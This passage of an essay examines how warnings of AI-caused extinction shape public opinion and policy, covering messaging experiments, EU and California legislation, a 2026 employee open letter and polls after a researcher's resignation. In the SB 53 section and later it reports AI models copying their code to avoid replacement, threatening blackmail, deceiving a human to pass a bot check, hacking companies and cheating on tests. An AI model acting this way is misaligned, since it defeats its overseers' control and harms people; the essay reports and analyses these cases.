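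The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Although the pessimistic statement had raised demand for government intervention the most, it had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad.

Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the statements affected actual signing. They could see only each petition's share of the signatures, which was 52% for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one.

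Campaigners sometimes point to behaviour outside experiments. The first sentence of the essay on extinction contrasts the roughly 300 people at a London march against extinction risk in February 2026 with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. This difference reflects the kinds of action as much as the messages, because marching takes far more effort than signing a petition and residents who oppose a data centre have a local decision to influence.

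### One message, three scores

The studies are easier to reconcile when applied to one message. Suppose a campaign tells people: "AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Congress should make companies pass independent safety tests before they release more powerful systems." No published experiment has tested this text, but the existing ones give some idea of how well it would work.

| Outcome | Question for readers | Closest evidence | Likely result |
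|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | How high is the risk that AI will cause extinction? | Roniger's fear article raised the share giving the highest rating from 2% to 9% | A clear rise |
| Policy support | Should Congress require these tests? | Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points | A rise of a few points, or less if most people already agree |
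| Action | Will you sign this petition now? | The same statement did not make people more willing to sign, and Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents ranked extinction last | Little or no change |

The message could count as a success if measured by concern and a failure if measured by signatures. The table's evidence is also indirect, since two of its three rows depend partly on an experiment about jobs.

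Suppose the campaign replaces the first sentence with "AI could take your job". Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking implies that more people would act. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues gives less reason to expect this, because a gloomy message about jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition. These findings are compatible if jobs are the best of several weak themes. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which may explain why the theme is weak.

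The same distinction explains why Roniger's fear article could make people more willing to learn about AI risk even though extinction came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking. Roniger compared an extinction warning with no message, while the ranking compared it with other messages. The ranking is relevant to a campaign that can use only one message, but the comparison with no message is more relevant to a scientist deciding whether to give an interview about extinction.

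Extinction may also rank low for a reason that has little to do with emotion. In a survey conducted after the Center for AI Safety published its sentence, Americans who disagreed with it explained why. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems were more important. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction and 22% that it was not a threat yet, while only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. People don't always know why they believe things, but taken at face value, these answers suggest that the objectors mostly disagreed about priorities and probabilities. They offer little support for the idea that the thought of death made people turn away.

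### Sponsors and short exposure

Many of these tests were run or funded by groups with a cause that the findings could help. Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on humanity's long-term future, helped to pay for Roniger's study. Social Change Lab's funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included a budget for a workshop to share its findings with campaigners. Engagious wanted a narrative that would win support for safety rules, and the FrameWorks Institute wanted one that would help people working on bias.

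The results may still be right. Some of the evidence against extinction messages comes from people who take extinction seriously, which makes it more credible than the same evidence from a technology company. But sponsors choose which texts are tested, and a test can only compare those texts. By the time Trippenbach and colleagues reported how extinction messages had performed, they already had three psychological reasons to expect such messages to fail. A fairer test would let supporters of each theme write its messages and agree in advance on which outcomes to measure.

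Most of the experiments also measured opinions within minutes of participants reading a single text. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they paid it far more attention than most political messages get. When 2,991 of them answered a second survey about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on support for intervention. The American presidential election and the collapse of Germany's government came between the two surveys, and the effect might have lasted longer without them.

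Campaigns repeat their messages, which could make the effects last, but they also face opponents. Of these studies, only the one by Engagious tested a case for safety rules against an opposing script, and participants found the opposing promises about health, food and growth hard to believe. Amsalem and Zoizner's review found that framing effects shrink when people meet competing frames, so one-sided experiments probably give estimates that are too high for a public debate in which AI companies also argue their side.

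### Messengers

Far fewer studies have examined who should deliver a warning. This is a serious gap because most readers can't check the argument themselves, so extinction warnings depend heavily on the authority of the scientists and executives who make them.

In the first round of its focus groups, Engagious presented catastrophic risk as a worry shared by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the reference to the executives with an account of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the warning no longer seemed like a far-fetched attempt to frighten them.

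Engagious credits the incident with the improvement. This is plausible, since a real event may well persuade people more than a chief executive's opinion. But the firm also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Only an experiment that changed one thing at a time could confirm that the incident caused the improvement.

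The only randomised comparison of messengers here is an online experiment on AI's energy use. Brodeur found that a negative message raised support for regulation and that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. That result may not hold for warnings about extinction. Readers can easily imagine a data centre using a lot of power, so they have less need to trust the speaker. Scientists and journalists are also both outsiders to the AI companies, while the sharpest dispute about extinction warnings concerns speakers who profit from AI.

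Agreement among experts might matter more than any one speaker. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI. The Center for AI Safety had a similar idea when it published a sentence signed by hundreds of experts. But experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so one could honestly say only that many of them are worried, and nobody knows whether that would persuade people as well as a consensus does.

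*Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 proposal by a communications professional, argues that AI campaigners, unlike climate campaigners, lack research into which messengers different parts of the public trust, and training for those messengers. It suggests doctors, scientists and religious leaders as possible messengers. An experiment could attribute the same warning to an AI executive, a scientist who has left the industry, a doctor or a priest, and record signatures as well as opinions. It could also tell some readers that the executive owns shares in the company, to test whether a speaker's financial interest weakens a warning.

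## The policy record from 2023 to early September 2026

Researchers can't randomly assign governments to hear extinction warnings, so evidence that the warnings changed policy has to come from what officials wrote, said and did, and in every case the policy could have had other causes.

### Signs that a frame influenced a policy

Four signs suggest that a frame influenced a policy: official texts use the frame's language, officials cite it, the timing fits, and the policy differs from what other concerns would have produced.

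Quoting a warning is weak evidence that it influenced policy, because quoting is easy and officials may do it to justify something they had already decided. The absence of the word "extinction" is also weak evidence, because a legislator who fears extinction may write "catastrophic" to avoid sounding alarmist. Timing can rule out a warning as the origin of a law but can rarely confirm it, because the pause letter and the extinction statement both came within six months of ChatGPT's release, which could also have prompted the law. The best evidence of influence is an unusual measure, provided we know what officials would have done without the warnings.

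For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). When asked about specific policies, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% retraining for workers and 52% audits of hiring software. A government concerned only with present harms would probably pass laws like these, but it would have less reason to make companies prove that they can shut down their own models.

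The table applies the four marks to the main cases.

| Case | Extinction language | Officials cite warnings | Timing fits | Unusual measure | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Only for a new scientific panel | Partly | Existing plans and competitiveness |
| EU rules on systemic risk | No | Little sign | Partly | Partly | ChatGPT's spread and present harms |
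| Bletchley and the safety institutes | "Catastrophic" | Yes | Mostly | Yes | National security |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | In committee papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Paris summit, 2025 | No | No | – | No | Competition and investment |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | In committee papers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Behaviour of models in tests |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | No, "control" instead | Not officials | Partly | Yes | Demonstrated capabilities |

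### The European Union

Von der Leyen (2023) was the most prominent official to repeat the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September 2023, she read it in full to the European Parliament but did little with it before turning to three proposals.

Von der Leyen first urged the Parliament and member states to finish the AI Act. Negotiators were already preparing for their next meeting on 2 October, according to Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. The warning may have added urgency, but it can't have prompted the Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021.

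Her second proposal was a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This proposal fits the warning better because it was new and treated AI as a global problem, though she described it as building on existing international talks.

She also promised to let AI start-ups train their models on Europe's supercomputers. Someone who mainly feared extinction would be unlikely to start by helping more companies train AI. The passage on AI came straight after one about making Europe more competitive, and that aim explains the promise much better than the warning does.

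The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, are a harder case. The 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring. On 11 May 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, parliamentary committees voted to add rules for the models behind tools like ChatGPT. Later that year, negotiators created a stricter category for models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

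The Act's preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves, so some of the concerns behind extinction warnings reached the text. But it also lists weapons, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. The Commission can also consider a model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, according to an expert report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Reach is relevant to the risk that one model's faults will spread through thousands of companies, but it is a poor guide to whether the model could escape human control. ChatGPT's rapid spread would probably have led to some rules for general-purpose models even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

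Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) see another sign of influence in the October 2024 appointment of Yoshua Bengio as chair of a working group on the code of practice that spells out these duties. This gave a prominent believer in the warnings a say in the details, but the Act was already law, so the appointment doesn't explain why the category exists.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The British government announced its AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in a signed declaration that did not mention extinction. The United States announced its own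 institute at the same time.

Officials cited the warning, and the summit's timing is consistent with the warning having influenced it. The timing is less clear for the British institute. It grew out of a taskforce whose funding the government announced in April, before the statement and only a month after the pause letter.

A public body that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities is also an unusual response to bias or fraud. National security is a stronger rival explanation, since any government might want to know whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote in 2024 that the American institute was developing guidance on "national security risks". The British institute's founding plans also covered loss of control, which extinction warnings explain better than national security does. National security concerns alone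 could probably have led governments to create the institutes, but the warnings seem to have widened what the institutes studied and influenced when they were created.

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio, which gave the warnings a lasting route into official documents. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition, and California legislators relied on it later that year.

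### California's SB 1047

The strongest evidence of influence comes from SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener that never became law. Outside organisations can sponsor bills in California, and three sponsored this one. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

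The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or at least $500 million of damage from such a cyberattack. The definition also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill's findings and definitions do not mention extinction, and humanity would survive almost all of these harms.

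Legislators were more direct in their papers on the bill. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) said the bill sought to avoid the "more catastrophic possibilities" experts had warned about. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opened with a letter from current and former AI company employees and reprinted the extinction statement and much of the pause letter. Using the employees' phrase, the committee wrote that losing control of AI could lead to "human extinction", and it judged the bill a strong response.

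The bill's content also fits the frame. Developers would have had to be able to shut a covered model down completely before they began training it, and to hire independent auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill applied only to models trained with roughly ten times as much computing power as any then in existence. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that the model behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm. So lawmakers were responding to predictions about future systems, because existing ones had not shown such abilities.

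The best rival explanation for the bill is fear of weapons and cyberattacks. According to Inside Global Tech, the bill borrowed concepts from President Biden's 2023 executive order. This explanation could account for the testing and incident reports. It fits the shutdown requirement less well, although many ordinary machines also need an off switch.

The list of supporters and opponents complicates the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to get regulation they like. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, supported the bill, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), although Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement. OpenAI evidently did not want these particular rules, but its opposition also fits the more cynical view that executives prefer general warnings to binding limits.

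### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the date on the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August, when the legislature passed the bill.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles the argument of people who put present harms first. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. On the day he rejected the bill, he signed a law requiring the state's emergency services to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties.

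Lobbying is the obvious alternative explanation for the veto. Kloczko, of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, reported before the decision that several members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill. That summer Newsom had warned that over-regulation could put the state in "a perilous position". Afterwards CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for stopping a bill that it thought would stifle innovation, and so did Google, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This doesn't prove that lobbying changed his mind, because he may have shared the industry's view from the start. Acting on his point about smaller models would also mean a broader law, which the industry would have liked even less.

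In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as protection against cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime, without mentioning extinction. He described the veto as a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

### Paris and SB 53

Governments soon became less willing to talk about extinction. The third international summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Brookings observed that policymakers there moved away from existential risks after two years of safety-focused conferences, and it welcomed the change.

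Competition best explains the shift. At the summit, France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and Vice-President Vance promoted American AI and warned against heavy regulation. Only weeks before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful and cheap model. Greater concern for present harms explains less of the shift. The final statement promised inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

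However, California passed a law on catastrophic AI risks seven months later. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. The Office of the Governor of California presented the law as a way to build public trust while supporting innovation, and its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), did not mention extinction.

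The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful oversight, or evading control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

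In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee quoted the extinction statement again but gave much more space to experiments. In one, a model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. In another, a model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. In 2024, the committee had relied mainly on experts' fears.

These tests are the best alternative to the existential-threat framing as an explanation for SB 53, though they don't replace it entirely. The committee also described a model that pretended to be visually impaired to get a human to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who had never heard warnings about loss of control might have thought this merely odd or funny. The warnings probably helped legislators see it as a reason for a law.

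One provision that is especially hard to trace to present harms requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

The influence of lobbying is easier to see in SB 53 than in the veto. According to the committee, legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic supported the amended bill, but the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it.

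### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later.

The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, said they were requesting tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary".

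The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. According to a rough count reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed.

The letter never mentions extinction. The blogger thezvi, who supports it, thinks this let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, criticized the letter for "softpedaling", complaining that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either the hacking incidents of that summer or the end of humanity. The 2023 statement had won a broad coalition by naming the worst outcome and leaving the remedy vague, whereas the employees agreed on a remedy.

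Demonstrated capabilities are the best rival explanation for the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change of mood to three announcements:

- On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades.
- On 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.
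- On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs.

The last announcement came a week before the letter, so it probably encouraged people to sign, but it can't have been the source of the idea, because Anthropic had called for something similar in June. Older fears also influenced how some signatories understood the events. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to survive. This is close to I. J. Good's 1965 argument, but with extinction as the likely outcome.

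Commercial interests matter too. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and a leading company would lose less from a coordinated slowdown than from slowing down alone. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers also worry that a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, which helps to explain why the signatories wanted international tools.

The American government had already begun to act as a gatekeeper for new models before the letter, after the Mythos announcement, and the signatories asked to build on that work.

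The letter's language soon reached state politics. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development". The five legislators, including Wiener, had led the passage of AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They cited neither the letter nor the 2023 statement. Instead, they pointed to agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called these events a "warning shot". The statement creates no legal duty, but it shows how far officials had moved from citing open letters to citing incidents when arguing for action.

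### Whether the warnings steered lawmakers

Bareis and colleagues argue that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy, and cite critics who believe bills like SB 1047 steer lawmakers towards speculative threats and away from immediate ones. As evidence that the bill is alarmist, they quote its aim of preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The phrase comes from the Assembly committee's summary, not from the bill, but it describes the bill fairly.

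Other parts of their case are weaker. They claim that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech in Paris or Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI.

The critics are right that SB 1047 addressed speculative threats, but there is less evidence that it distracted lawmakers from immediate ones. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, according to Hatz and colleagues. Fourteen became law that year, and many dealt with specific problems such as police use of AI, profiling and deepfakes in political advertising. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 AI bills, nearly all on present harms or everyday uses of AI. Legislators might have passed more without the debate over SB 1047, but they were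 not ignoring these subjects.

Defenders of catastrophic-risk laws add that the duties these laws impose also help with present harms. Testing can reveal ordinary faults, incident reports show officials what is going wrong, and protected whistleblowers can expose any kind of misconduct. The experts Newsom consulted after the veto made a similar argument for transparency. They pointed to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and recommended a system for reporting harm from AI.

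This defence is sound in principle, but SB 53 gives it limited support. Developers must report only incidents that involve death, injury, a catastrophic risk that has led to harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. Neither a biased hiring tool nor a fraud using a cloned voice would normally qualify. The whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. The EU's AI Act supports the defence better because its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

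## A case study: the resignation warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, five days after the state legislators had called that summer's incidents a warning shot. Explaining his resignation on the social platform X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The real audience was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can account for several.

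Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The same week, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better methods he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that most people could then die.

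Hubinger gave both a likelihood and a date, which the Center for AI Safety's sentence had not. Coxon's accusation was narrower than the word "gambling" suggests. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

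### Why this warning spread

Other insiders had resigned with similar warnings, but far fewer people noticed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about one million.

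Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry in the meantime, mostly because of data centres. A majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. People who were already angry with AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst about them.

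The earlier resignations don't fit this explanation well. Sharma posted just as opinion was turning against data centres, but got about a sixth as many views as Leike, who posted when hardly anyone opposed them. Three posts are too few to establish a pattern, but the backlash evidently didn't guarantee that a resignation post would be widely viewed.

Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can begin for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right. But this explanation would fit almost any post that became popular.

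The posts also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests by calling Leike's "nearly identical". Leike's best-known line was about a company's priorities and Sharma's was vague about the danger, whereas Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Besides Hubinger, the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton endorsed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive".

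That summer's hacking incidents, which involved both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, had made the danger easier to picture. But most people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the OpenAI incident, so it could have prepared only part of the public. The most likely explanation is that a blunt claim, confirmed by insiders, reached an audience that was already hostile, though luck may also have contributed.

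### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, so many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Coxon had anticipated the accusation of marketing and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He later told Axios that he had resigned before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Employees must stay for six months to receive their shares, and he had stayed for four.

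This is a good answer to the charge that he was promoting Anthropic's shares. It answers the charge of promoting the industry less fully, because he still owned shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing a public offering. He could gain if frightening people makes leading AI companies look valuable. But his post accused OpenAI of recklessness, and the slowdown his argument implies could cost its shareholders a great deal. Giving up money is evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, though he could still be mistaken about the danger.

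Coxon's sacrifice also doesn't clear Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic. The content of Hubinger's post helps him more. A company might like investors to hear that its technology is powerful, but it would be unlikely to tell them, just before selling shares, that it had no plan for controlling that technology.

About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products, according to a poll reported in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The firm Public First conducted the poll of 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September.

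People could distrust the leaders of AI companies and still share their worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% held both views. Distrust may still have made some people less worried, as the hype theory predicts.

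### Polls before and after the warning

The September polls produced alarming headlines, but most of their questions had no earlier results to compare with. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That title overstates the findings, because the poll asked people how large the risk was, not how frightened they were, and someone who chose "moderate" may have been calm.

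The 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% cannot be compared with the earlier poll results from YouGov and The Argument because the questions differ. Quinnipiac's figure includes 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned.

Quinnipiac repeated one useful question, which asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans thought so in March, up 11 points in a year. In September, the figure was 53%. Opinion of AI had therefore worsened well before Coxon resigned, and it stayed about the same through the most widely seen extinction warning so far. This is evidence against a large change in how Americans felt about AI generally. It is weaker evidence about their views on extinction, because a person can expect AI to be useful in the next year and still expect it to be disastrous a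 decade later.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In May, 71% had told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast*). AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and YouGov doesn't, so the lower figure in September doesn't necessarily mean that opinion softened. Most respondents already held this view in May, so the September warnings did not create the majority.

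| Question | Before 8 September | September 2026 | Same question and pollster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% | Yes, Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% | Yes, YouGov, but over three years |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% | Yes, YouGov, but over three years |
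| AI is developing too fast | 71% (May 2026) | 64% | No, two pollsters |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | – | 63% | No earlier figure |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | – | 73% | No earlier figure |

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* did report a rise in worry after the week's warnings, but "impact" can include jobs as well as extinction. Two days after Coxon's post, YouGov had asked more narrowly whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026)). That wording is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction is possible but improbable could reasonably pick either answer.

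The polls agree more on what Americans wanted done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. Some of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen slowing down if it had been an option.

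In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Such standards are ordinary regulation, not the emergency measures that securitisation theory predicts people will demand. Since 73% were concerned about survival but only 30% wanted a halt, most of the worried public seems to regard AI as a matter for inspectors.

### Whether concern is becoming partisan

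Until recently, AI divided Americans less than most political subjects. Before the 2024 election, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked which presidential candidate would better handle each of several issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans chose Kamala Harris, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest gap on any issue tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were at least 75 points.

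Liberals and conservatives have become divided on YouGov's question about extinction. In 2023, liberals were slightly less concerned than conservatives. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more concerned, while conservatives' concern had barely changed. So far, then, the right has not responded to the left's concern by dismissing the danger.

Much of the division existed before Coxon resigned. In March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, and that attitudes had shifted along party lines by August 2026.

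A likely cause is the change of president. People often adopt the views of politicians they like and reject the views of those they dislike, and the Trump administration has promoted AI. That would explain why liberals grew more worried. It explains conservatives less well, since they should have become less worried. Perhaps their growing unease about jobs and electricity bills roughly offset the president's optimism.

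How partisan the public looks in September depends heavily on the question:

- On whether AI's risks are "very serious", 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans agreed in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)).
- On whether AI is developing too fast, the figures in AP-NORC's survey were 76% and 54%.
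- On whether AI poses at least a moderate risk to humanity, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters thought so in the Politico poll. The two groups were equally likely to call destruction "almost certain".
- On whether the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to AP-NORC, and about eight in ten adults said yes.

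The parties' supporters differ most on how serious and urgent the problem is, and much less on whether people should stay in charge of AI. Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, so people may answer a question about speed by siding with him or against him. A question about control is less likely to prompt this, because no politician campaigns for losing control of AI.

Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, either. Labow reports that about 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was the better of the two on AI. Concern about extinction is becoming more common on the left, but voters have not yet split along party lines over whether to fear AI.

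### The political response

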